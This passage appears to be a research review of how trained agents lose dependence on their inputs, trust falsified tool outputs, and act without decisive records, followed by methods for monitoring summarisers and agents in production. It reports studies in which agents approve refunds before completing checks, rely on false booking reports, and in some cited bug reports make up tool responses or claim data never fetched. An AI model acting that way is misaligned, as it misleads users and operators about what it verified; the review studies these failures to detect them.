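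The idea is the same as shuffling summaries among documents, except that the model's own probabilities measure the fit. It doesn't require deciding which words or facts should match, or using a second model.

### Input dependence fell before success did

Wang and colleagues trained agents on seven tasks and focused on four. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid and earns a reward only by reaching the goal. The other two were a set of mathematics questions and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The remaining tasks involved web search, shopping on a simulated website and programming. Most runs used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, which made 16 attempts at each of 8 prompts per training step, for up to 400 steps.

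Without a remedy, retrieval accuracy declined well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Format checks didn't reveal the problem, because some runs had nearly perfect formatting but low input dependence. The reasoning also became shorter in all eight settings where the researchers tracked its length. Length is easy to monitor, but a model may also write less because it has become more efficient.

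Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the researchers' measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, where 1 means the runs are in the same order on both and 0 means the two are unrelated. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so runs with higher entropy did slightly worse, if anything.

A correlation of 0.39 is moderate. The measure accounts for only about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in the runs' ranking by success. Some of the runs used a remedy that tends to raise both input dependence and success, which may explain part of the correlation.

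### When every attempt earns the same reward

The proposed cause lies in how training compares attempts. The signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail, every difference is zero and the puzzle teaches the model nothing about which reasoning works. More generally, the variance of the rewards limits the size of the task's contribution to an update:

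size of task update ≤ C × √Var(R | X)

Here R is the reward, X is the prompt and C is a constant. Training usually adds two terms, a penalty for drifting away from the original model and a bonus for varied output. Both apply to every prompt, whether or not the rewards differ. When rewards hardly vary, these terms dominate, and Wang and colleagues argue that they make the reasoning for different prompts more alike.

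Measurements of the updates fit this account. The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task's contribution grew from group to group, while the contributions of the other two terms stayed about the same. In a more direct test on Sokoban, they sorted the prompts into quarters at each step and trained four models, each on a different quarter.

| Reward variance of training prompts | Success rate | Input dependence | Entropy |
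|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence fell with each row down the table, while entropy in the bottom row was close to entropy in the top row. The lower success rates are weaker evidence for the explanation, because a model would learn little anyway from puzzles it always solves or always fails.

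The role of the drift penalty is also puzzling, because the penalty keeps a model close to its original version and so ought to preserve whatever input dependence that version had. The bonus for variety is a more plausible cause, since a model can earn it with varied boilerplate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the task signal and the other terms may not separate as cleanly as their analysis assumes.

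Their remedy is to skip prompts whose rewards hardly vary. At each step, they rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for 90% of the total variance. If five prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10, so they keep only the first two. In one Sokoban experiment, this rule kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

The table shows each model's best success rate without the filter, in percent, with the change due to filtering in brackets. PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO are training algorithms.

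| Task | Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Llama3.2-3B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 (+16.0) | 12.1 (+9.0) | 12.1 (−0.4) | 42.4 (+4.9) | 24.4 (+18.8) |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 (+10.9) | 70.9 (−3.0) | 23.2 (+0.6) | 85.0 (−0.6) | 84.6 (−0.2) |
| Mathematics | 92.6 (+0.6) | 91.2 (+1.2) | 91.2 (+1.4) | 84.0 (+11.7) | 86.1 (+3.7) |
| Countdown | 97.9 (0.0) | 95.7 (+2.2) | 96.5 (+1.4) | 97.7 (+0.3) | 99.2 (−1.2) |

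Success rose in 30 of the 40 comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 2. The largest gains, of more than 50 points, were on FrozenLake, with a model that can also process images. Most of the losses were under one point, which is probably within the noise. The unfiltered success rate of Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban ranged from 12.1% to 24.2% across experiments, which differed in the training algorithm and how many prompts shared the same 128 attempts.

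Filtering helps most when some prompts have much higher reward variance than others. In two Sokoban settings where it helped, the standard deviation of the variances was larger than their mean. In a FrozenLake setting where it lowered success by 5 points, the standard deviation was only 0.33 times the mean, so the filter was discarding prompts that were about as useful as those it kept. Randomness in the task also weakens filtering. Its advantage disappeared when FrozenLake was so slippery that at least 80% of moves were random, because the rewards varied by luck.

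### What a matching trace leaves open

High input dependence did not always come with a high success rate. The table compares four ways of choosing prompts or attempts for training on Sokoban. Wang and colleagues recorded retrieval accuracy when each run reached its best success rate.

| Selection rule | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Success ever fell below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 54% | Yes |
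| Reward variance, top 90% of the total | 38% | 84% | No |
| Reward variance, a different cut-off (min-p 0.2) | 45% | 36% | No |
| Length of the output | 16% | 91% | Yes |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the least successful had the highest, so a developer who chose between these models by retrieval accuracy would have picked the worst. A falling score is still a reason to read some of the traces. Even the 36% is far above the 12.5% expected by chance for a batch of eight prompts, so "collapse" is a strong word for some of these runs.

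A trace can also match its prompt just by copying details, like a summary that copies only a name. An agent that listed the position of every box and then gave the same generic advice every time would get a perfect retrieval score. In later turns, the prompt also includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, so a trace that repeats phrases from that reasoning could match even if the agent ignored every observation. Some versions of the measure avoid this second problem by scoring only the first turn.

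It is also unclear how far the results apply to the leading agents of late 2026. Most of the models tested had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 14 billion. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on commercial models, because it needs the full reasoning and the probability of that reasoning under other prompts. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) could study only summaries of GPT and Gemini models' reasoning in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, because the companies' interfaces did not provide the full text.

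Reasoning that ignores the prompt matters most if it determines the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test that combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that fitted the substituted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning it received. It gave the action it had originally chosen for the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. An agent that produces the same reasoning for different prompts could therefore take the same action for all of them.

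The link between written reasoning and action was weaker in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026). A model trained to judge between possible actions chose correctly in 86.50% of 400 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, and in 80.75% when it chose directly. It evidently used the situation in most cases without writing anything down, so poor reasoning doesn't prove that the model ignored the input when choosing an action, and the action has to be tested separately.

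### Observations that change nothing

A finished agent can ignore an observation it has received. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, give the example of an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. It sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one.

The researchers collected 100 cases in which the agent neglected an observation, and used yes-or-no questions to find out what the model took to be true at three points. Before the action, it favored neither answer. After the action but before seeing the result, it was confident of something false, and the observation then shifted its answer only slightly. Adding a correct description of the situation raised the success rate, though the description may have included useful facts that the agent had not yet seen. Because the researchers selected cases where the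 failure had occurred, the answers help explain it but don't show how often it occurs.

Agents did better when they had to predict the result of an action, compare the prediction with the observation, and update a written summary of the situation. One trained model with 3 billion parameters improved its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2, using a standard prompt, improved only from 55.7% to 56.4% on familiar tasks.

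### Acting without a decisive record

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents check the facts before taking a consequential action. Before refunding a charge, for example, the agent has to establish that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count. Software checks the record of tool calls, so the test doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its reasons.

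Even when every record was available, agents often acted too soon. In the cases that called for one action, agents made between 37.0% and 66.9% of their attempts before completing the required checks. The range covers ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. After completing the checks, agents in nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

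An agent's accuracy in judging proposed actions is a poor guide to how well it acts. Three agents correctly judged whether a proposed action should go ahead in at least 95% of one set of cases, but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

Lin and colleagues then took 43 of the single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable, leaving the instructions and tools unchanged. They ran three agents, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The share of cases in which the agents acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, so none of them ignored the record completely. But they still acted without it in 46.5% to 53.5% of the completed runs.

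Some of these actions may have been right, because a charge can qualify for a refund even if the agent never sees the proof, but they were still ungrounded.

For 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed a field in a record so that it contradicted a condition for acting. This cut the share of cases in which the agents acted by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. The drop was larger than when the record was missing, but this does not show that contradictions reduce action more, because only about half of the cases were tested this way. In a second harness, the DeepSeek agent acted in 5 of 20 matched cases whether the record was missing or contradictory. The GLM agent acted in 5 of 22 cases when the record was missing and 6 of 22 when it was contradictory.

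In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that should have supplied it. Lin and colleagues don't conclude from this that the agents noticed the gap and acted anyway, because the call doesn't establish that the agent asked for that particular record or learned it was missing before acting. Some runs without an action ended in invalid output, so not all of them count as correct refusals. The agents called the affected tool more often when the record was missing, an average of 2.57 times instead of 1.12 for DeepSeek, so something in the tool's responses had changed their behaviour.

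To find out what would stop the agents, the researchers changed how the case was presented while the record stayed unavailable. The table shows the number of runs, out of 43, in which an agent acted.

| Agent | Record missing | Relevant tool responses supplied | Requester says the record is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 |

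Even when the tool responses were supplied, ensuring that the agents had the relevant information, they still acted in 30% to 42% of cases. The reduction was clearly larger than chance could explain only for Qwen. The requester's assurance that someone had already checked the record had a stronger effect. Surprisingly, it made all three agents act much less often, perhaps because it drew attention to the missing record or looked like an attempt at fraud. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had little effect, and each agent acted 20 or 21 times.

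### Trusting faulty tools

Tests of input dependence reward a system for changing its answer when the input changes. Yang and colleagues show why this can be a mistake. They let 14 models use a tool and then falsified its output. In the search test, for example, they changed the results for a question about the German chancellor to name a former one, Olaf Scholz.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is calculated the same way, but only for questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool. The table gives averages for plausible errors.

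| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, for factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model, for summaries of documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution, for arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", a model passed the test by following its input, but here it passes by resisting it. A measure of input dependence cannot distinguish the two situations, because a model should follow its input only if that input is trustworthy.

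A high adoption rate can be reasonable. Finding the same name in several search results is good grounds for believing it, especially if the office could have changed hands since the model was trained. This justification is weaker when the model could answer without searching, and it doesn't apply to nonsensical errors. When the search results gave the chancellor's name as "11", or made a similar substitution, models adopted the error 12.6% of the time. Four more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, also adopted plausible errors in about half of a smaller set of questions, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

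On arithmetic tasks, six models adopted wrong results 40.2% of the time when the results came from running code, but 1.8% of the time when a user supplied them. The gap does not measure trust alone, because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use. It does suggest that testing an agent by pasting false text into a prompt may not show how it treats the same text from a tool.

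The reasoning sometimes suggested that an agent had caught a mistake that its final answer still contained. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models adopted a wrong result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Yet across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained adopted errors included a warning to the user.

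Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, asked whether an agent with a bad tool would do better with no information at all. They changed only what the tool returned, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. They scored HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, by word overlap with the correct answer, and FEVER, a fact-checking task, by the percentage of correct verdicts.

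| Task and model | Correct information | No information | Information from the wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

In a test that swapped documents, the wide gap between the first and last columns would look like excellent dependence on the input. The middle column shows that this dependence can do harm, because the agents did far worse with the wrong pages than with none. But some of the low scores may reflect sensible behaviour, since an agent that replied that the pages did not contain the answer would score zero on HotpotQA, just like one that gave a wrong answer based on them.

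Wrong information did less harm when the agent could find better information later. When only the early results were misleading, the Qwen model scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to its normal 44.8. But teaching an agent to reject bad results has limited value if the agent has no better source of information. Even if Qwen2.5-7B recognised every wrong page and answered from memory, it would score only about 22.

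### Whether the agent saw the contradiction

An agent that repeats a tool's error may never have seen evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates this case from the more serious one, in which the agent saw the evidence and relied on the error anyway. In one test, an agent tries to change a flight booking. The tool reports success, but the booking is unchanged, which the agent can discover by reading it again.

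In 101 of 141 runs, or 72%, the agent acted or replied as though the change had gone through. Only 17 of those agents had seen the unchanged booking before they first relied on the report. Another 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never saw it. Combining these figures with those for the remaining runs gives a clearer picture:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Relied on the false report |
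|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Most agents that looked at the booking in time avoided the error, so the main weakness in this test was failing to check. The agents chose when to look, and models differed greatly, so the comparison is not an experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs.

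In 115 matched runs, He and colleagues also removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. The number of agents that saw the evidence in time fell from 54 to 0, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115.

Another of their tests moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. Every agent received both dates in the same tool response, yet the agents used the impossible return date in all 149 runs. To notice the contradiction, they had to compare two parts of the same record, whereas the unchanged booking plainly disagreed with the tool's report.

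Prompting models to check their tools' results can help a little. When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify conflicting results by using their tools again, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew reduced adoption in search further, to 67.6%, but it also made them more sceptical of correct search results, lowering their accuracy with those from 94.2% to 90.9%.

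Training on examples of resisting false results brought only small or inconsistent gains, although the models' internal activity seems to reflect some of the errors. In the arithmetic test, probes of this activity in three open models distinguished false tool results from correct ones with an AUC of at least 0.993. When the researchers shifted the activity further in the direction associated with false results, the models generally adopted fewer errors, but at the strongest setting all three also became less accurate when the tool was right.

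## Monitoring summarisation and agent systems without correct answers

Operators of summarisers and agents rarely have correct answers to check outputs against, but they can usually store the inputs and outputs and run the system again. This lets them count repeated outputs, match outputs to inputs, and rerun a sample with changed documents.

### Failures that raise no alarm

Software teams typically monitor how many requests fail and how long they take. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that few organisations have reliable ways to assess a language model's output beyond these figures. An ungrounded summary arrives on time and without an error message, so this monitoring misses it.

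*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 failures documented in court papers, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. Of these, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent.

The 53% is only a rough guide. Five of the silent cases were failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer checked only the type of failure, for 20 incidents. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not a language model.

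A developer's account, *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026), explains how such a failure happened in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday its daily scan scored a couple of dozen items for a user and found none relevant. The model's response had hit its length limit and stopped partway. Software meant to repair damaged responses then returned data with the wrong labels. The next program could not find any scores under those labels, so it set every score to zero. The result looked like a week without good matches. Over the next three days the same fault appeared in two other parts of the system.

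The developer proposes that the repair software return either complete data or nothing, and that the next program check the labels before it fills in a zero. Neither fix needs a model call. The identical scores were a useful warning, but the software that read the response produced them, so they were not evidence that the model had ignored the items.

### Logging what the model received

A search of recent preprints found no field trial of a monitor built from sameness tests. The operator of a contract-summarising service, for example, would therefore have to set the monitor's thresholds using the service's own data.

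The first step is to log the exact text that reached the model, after any conversion or shortening. The log should also contain the prompt version, the model name, the raw response, the reason the response ended and the summary the customer received. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) warns that without such records nobody can reliably work out why a particular result occurred weeks earlier. At 20,000 characters per contract, the texts would take up about 200 megabytes a day, so confidentiality is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage.

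Ordinary software can count inputs that are empty, unusually short, exactly at the length limit or identical to one another. It can also count responses that reach their own length limit and fields that disappear between the raw response and the delivered summary. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a similar monitor for data pipelines, which uses fixed rules to track the number of rows and the share of empty values. This can reveal a filter that has silently dropped 95% of the data.

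### Counting repeats field by field

Before comparing summaries, the software should remove headings and other template wording. It shouldn't remove every phrase the outputs share, because that would also remove the stock summaries the monitor is meant to detect.

The software then extracts the supplier, price, end date and other required facts, and counts how often each value occurs, with a separate count for "not found".

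When a value becomes unusually common, the next step is to search the logged contracts for it. Suppose 40 summaries give a price of $18,500. If 38 of the contracts contain that figure, they may share a standard fee, or the model may be copying an irrelevant number. If only three contain it, the model probably invented the price in most of the other summaries. The search has to allow for different formats, such as "$1.2m" and "1,200,000", and for totals that the model calculated. Searching for values that occur only once may also catch a single invented price.

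Some measures of variety can stay high even as a system's outputs narrow to fewer categories. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) proposes tracking repeats and entropy, and simulates a system whose outputs narrow from 20 categories to 8 and then to 3. The entropy score was 0.965 at the start and 0.973 in one of the weeks with only 8 categories. Pandey evidently divided the score by the highest entropy possible for the categories that still appeared, so the loss of 12 categories did not lower it. Dividing by the maximum for the original 20 would have given about 0.68 with 8 categories and 0.32 with 3. The simulation also held accuracy nearly constant, so it can't show whether variety falls before accuracy in a real system.

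### Comparing summaries with contracts

Similar contracts should have similar summaries, so the monitor has to compare the contracts as well as the summaries. A small embedding model turns each contract and summary into numbers that represent its meaning. The monitor then looks for pairs of summaries that are much more alike than their contracts. Two renewals with the same supplier might have a similarity of 0.97 in both comparisons, which is fine, but a pair with a similarity of 0.97 between summaries and only 0.45 between contracts is worth investigating.

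Ten thousand documents form about 50 million pairs. One computer can compare them all once it has the embeddings, but a random sample is enough for a daily average. Standard clauses should be removed from the contracts first because they make unrelated contracts look alike and hide the problem.

Next, the software tests whether it can match each summary to its own contract. It scores the summary against that contract and 19 others of the same kind, as in a permutation test. If the summary were unrelated to all 20, its own contract would score highest only 5% of the time. The software should remove names before scoring, so that a copied name isn't enough for a match.

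Counting the dates, amounts and technical terms that a summary shares with a contract takes little compute. An open model could instead calculate how probable each summary is given each contract, but scoring each summary against 20 contracts would take 200,000 calculations a day.

### Rerunning a sample

Logs can't show what the model would have written if the document had been different. To find out, the operator could pick 100 contracts at random each day and make three new calls for each, using:

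- **The same contract:** this shows how much summaries vary by chance. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026), a study of this variation, recommends judging summarisers on several runs.
- **A blank document:** the system should report that it has nothing to summarise. If it writes a summary anyway, the operator can search the day's real outputs for similar text.
- **A different contract of the same kind:** the summary should describe the new contract. If it still gives the old price, the model is getting that price from somewhere else, such as the customer record.

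The rest of the prompt should stay the same. If nothing in it is specific to the customer or file, swapping contracts amounts to an ordinary run on another contract, so editing a single fact is a better test.

Swaps are also more reliable than blanks when information appears more than once. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a prompt affect a model's output, using prompts from open-source software and four small open models. When they added two more copies of a value to the prompt, removing the original became a poor test of whether the model had used it, with AUROC falling from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69. Replacing the original with another value still scored 0.88–0.92. Blanking the contract might therefore leave a summary unchanged if the customer record repeats the main facts.

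Replacing the input once doesn't always show whether it matters. Xu and colleagues found 84 cases in which one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it.

A sample of 100 works best for finding widespread failures. If 1% of contracts cause a problem, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If 5% do, the chance is below 1%.

The table compares the daily cost of these checks with the cost of asking a language model whether each summary used its contract. The dollar figures assume $0.041 per judgement, which is what Xu and colleagues paid for a similar question about one input and one output. Judging long contracts would cost more.

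| Check | What it needs | Added cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or truncated text, software errors | Stored logs | Ordinary computing |
| Repeated values | Stored logs, and perhaps a cheap model to extract fields | Ordinary computing, or up to 10,000 short calls |
| Similarity and matching | Stored logs and a small embedding model | About 20,000 embeddings |
| Reruns of 100 contracts | 300 new calls to the summariser | At most about 3% of the summariser's bill |
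| Model judgement of 300 summaries | 300 new calls to a judge | About $12 |
| Model judgement of every summary | 10,000 new calls to a judge | About $410 |

Using real contracts as swaps avoids the cost of writing replacements, which was about $0.015 each for Xu and colleagues.

### Adapting the monitor to agents

An agent's inputs include every tool result, so the log should include the tool's full response, the version the agent saw and what the agent did next. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) used such records to investigate wrong answers from agents that run a chemistry simulator. The researchers reran all 11,007 simulator calls to establish what each agent had computed, seen and answered. The way the tool delivered its results affected how often agents answered with the correct value, but hardly affected how often they computed it.

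An operator without correct answers can still check whether the agent called the tool and whether a value in its answer appears in any tool result. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites bug reports in which a model made up a tool's response or claimed to have data without calling the tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a disaster-relief task that required agents to verify supplies with a tool the researchers had removed. One agent hallucinated without calling any tools, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was missing.

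The log should also record the age of the data and any missing fields. Pandey describes a customer-profile service that began timing out. The system substituted stored or default values that had the right format but lacked important fields, and wrong approvals increased although the logs showed no failures. Counting such partial responses requires no model calls.

For an agent, the operator can compare actions with the facts that should determine them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests, and the records show that half qualify. If it approves 450 of the 500 that qualify and 440 of the 500 that don't, eligibility makes almost no difference to its decisions. The overall approval rate of 89% might look normal to an operator who didn't know how many requests qualified.

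Reruns should take place in a copy of the system where no real money moves. The agent receives the correct tool result, no result or a result from another case, much as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. An agent that follows another case's result is using the tool's output without checking it, which was a common fault in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

The monitor also has to compare the final action with the original request. In another of Pandey's cases, a system confused a client with a near-duplicate at the first step. Every later step used the wrong client's profile and passed its own checks, and the error took several days to find.

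### Why most alarms can be false

When ungrounded outputs are rare, even a fairly accurate check mostly flags grounded ones. For example, if 1% of 10,000 summaries are ungrounded, and a check flags 60% of these and 2% of the grounded ones, it flags 60 ungrounded summaries and 198 grounded ones.

| | Ungrounded | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
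| All summaries | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The precision (the share of alarms that are right) is 60/258, or 23%. Reading all the alarms at five minutes each would take more than 21 hours, and the check would still miss 40 ungrounded summaries. If 10% of summaries were ungrounded, the same check would have a precision of 77%.

Real detectors have the same problem. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested a detector on responses from six models in *Grounding Probes*. Overall, 34.9% of the responses contained unsupported content, and the detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bad responses caught, was 0.763. For two of the models, only about 10% of responses were bad, and F1 fell to about 0.40.

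A second check on the flagged summaries can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 36 of the 60 true alarms and about 4 of the 198 false ones, raising precision to 90%. But the two checks together would miss 64 of the 100 ungrounded summaries. Their errors would probably also overlap, since two checks for repetition can both flag the same standard contract.

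People can estimate how many summaries are ungrounded by checking a small sample against the contracts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such human labels with many labels from a model. In a simple version, suppose a model judges 3% of all summaries ungrounded. In a sample that people also read, the model flags 2.5% but the readers find only 1%. The model's rate is 1.5 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 1.5 points from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 1.5% for all summaries. The full method also allows for uncertainty, and raises an alarm only when the error rate is clearly above its usual level plus a chosen margin.

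### Testing a whole batch

Individual alarms can be unreliable even when their total is informative. If every summary were sound, the check would flag about 200 a day. The standard deviation, which measures ordinary day-to-day variation, would be

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

A day with 258 alarms is therefore about four standard deviations above normal. The operator can be fairly sure something has changed, even though any one alarm is probably false. With only 1,000 summaries, the check would produce about 26 alarms instead of the normal 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

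This calculation assumes that the alarms are independent, but contracts from one customer often arrive together and resemble each other. The variation on past days is therefore a safer guide than the formula. However, if 1% of summaries have always been ungrounded, 258 alarms will look normal against a baseline from past days.

Dividing a batch by customer, document type or model version can help locate the fault. Suppose all 100 ungrounded summaries come from one customer who sent 200 contracts. The check would flag about 62 of that customer's summaries, compared with the normal 4, and 60 of those flags would be correct. But testing many groups increases the number of false alarms. With 50 independent groups and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 39% chance of at least one.

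*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that hospitals monitor tools as a group when they perform the same kind of task. If discharge instructions and visit notes both depend on summarisation, they may share a fault that is hard to see in either one alone.

### Detecting a change over time

A small, lasting increase in sameness may not look alarming on any single day. Change-point detection tries to find when a series of measurements starts to follow a different pattern. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method of scoring each interaction, combining the scores into a running statistic, and raising an alarm when that statistic crosses a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

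One common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is how many standard deviations day t's count is above average. Subtracting 0.5 stops small fluctuations from accumulating, and the sum can't fall below zero. The table uses the earlier average of 200 alarms and standard deviation of 14, with a limit of 5 for the sum. The daily counts are invented.

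| Day | Alarms from the check | Standard deviations above normal | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 224 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 215 | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 230 | 2.14 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 219 | 1.36 | 4.29 |
| 6 | 226 | 1.86 | 5.64 |

No day's count reaches 242, which is three standard deviations above normal, but the sum passes its limit on day 6. If the counts vary independently and follow a bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 900 days. On average, it takes about six days to detect a lasting rise of 21 alarms a day. A daily limit of 242 would take about 15 days and give false alarms slightly more often.

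A fixed count can detect only the kind of change that it measures. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, built monitors that learn what to look for as texts arrive. The method works like a series of bets:

1. Using only earlier texts, choose a feature that may have become more common, such as a missing price.
2. Score the next text for that feature and subtract the average score in a calibration set from before any change. The difference is the return, r.
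3. Update the running total with M = (1 + previous M) × (1 + λr), where λ is the size of the bet.
4. Raise an alarm when M reaches a chosen limit.

Suppose 20% of the calibration summaries lack a price and λ is 0.5. A new summary without a price has a return of 0.8, which multiplies the total by 1.4. One with a price has a return of −0.2, which multiplies it by 0.9. If nothing has changed, the average return is about zero, so the bets don't gain on average.

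With a limit of 100, the average wait for a false alarm should be at least 100 texts. This guarantee is approximate for a small calibration set, but 30 texts were enough in the researchers' tests. An operator producing 10,000 summaries a day would need a limit of about a million to allow one false alarm every 100 days, or could monitor daily totals instead.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on AI-drafted clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than monitors with fixed measures. This was close to a field test of detecting change, but it did not test whether the notes were grounded in their input. After the update, clinicians needed to make fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary text, and many rheumatologists thought the notes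 had improved, so an alarm may mean that a system has got better.

An operator can check whether the model itself has changed by regularly sending it the same short prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this every hour for more than four months with 189 commercial model services. It reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. These tests cost little because each needs only one token of output. They can also detect problems other than a new model, such as the routing errors mentioned in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which send requests to misconfigured servers.

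### What to check after an alarm

The order of checks matters because a fault early in the system can look like a fault in the model. A blank file, for example, can make a model write its default output. The operator should therefore check for:

1. **Missing or truncated input.** Open the logged text for several of the flagged summaries. If it is blank, shortened or from the wrong file, fix the delivery and run the summaries again.
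2. **A software default.** Compare the raw responses with the delivered summaries. If the responses differ but the delivered values are identical, the fault is in the software that processed them, as it was at Loud Camel.
3. **Shared boilerplate.** Look for the repeated text in the prompt and the contracts. It may be legitimate, but a number that appears in every contract can still be the wrong one, as the small-business threshold may have been in the Veterans Affairs case.
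4. **A model default.** If complete contracts with different facts produced the same raw response, rerun some of them with blank documents and with one fact changed. If the repeated text comes back either way, the model is probably not using the contracts.

The first three checks usually need only stored logs. Xie suggests interim measures such as switching to a fallback, sending outputs to people for review or suspending the affected feature.

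### Checking claims and reading activations

Other methods examine each output separately, so they can catch a failure that happens only once. Claim checking splits a summary into statements and tests whether the source supports each one. It can find one invented sentence in an otherwise good summary, but a long summary may need many checks.

A checker's strictness matters as much as its quality. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared several checkers on 208 scientific claims. AttrScore-3B, a small model that runs on one graphics processor, accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but rejected 92% of the unsupported ones. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.87, so most of the difference came from their acceptance thresholds. The researchers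 chose the small model because it was cheaper. In a monitor for rare errors, GPT-4o at that threshold would reject more than half of all supported claims.

Claim checking can also pass a useless summary. "This contract provides maintenance services" may be true of a thousand contracts, so every copy would pass. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scoring only the accuracy of what a model says rewards models for saying little, and that also scoring how much they cover changes how the models rank. Counting repeats can expose a stock sentence even when the source supports it.

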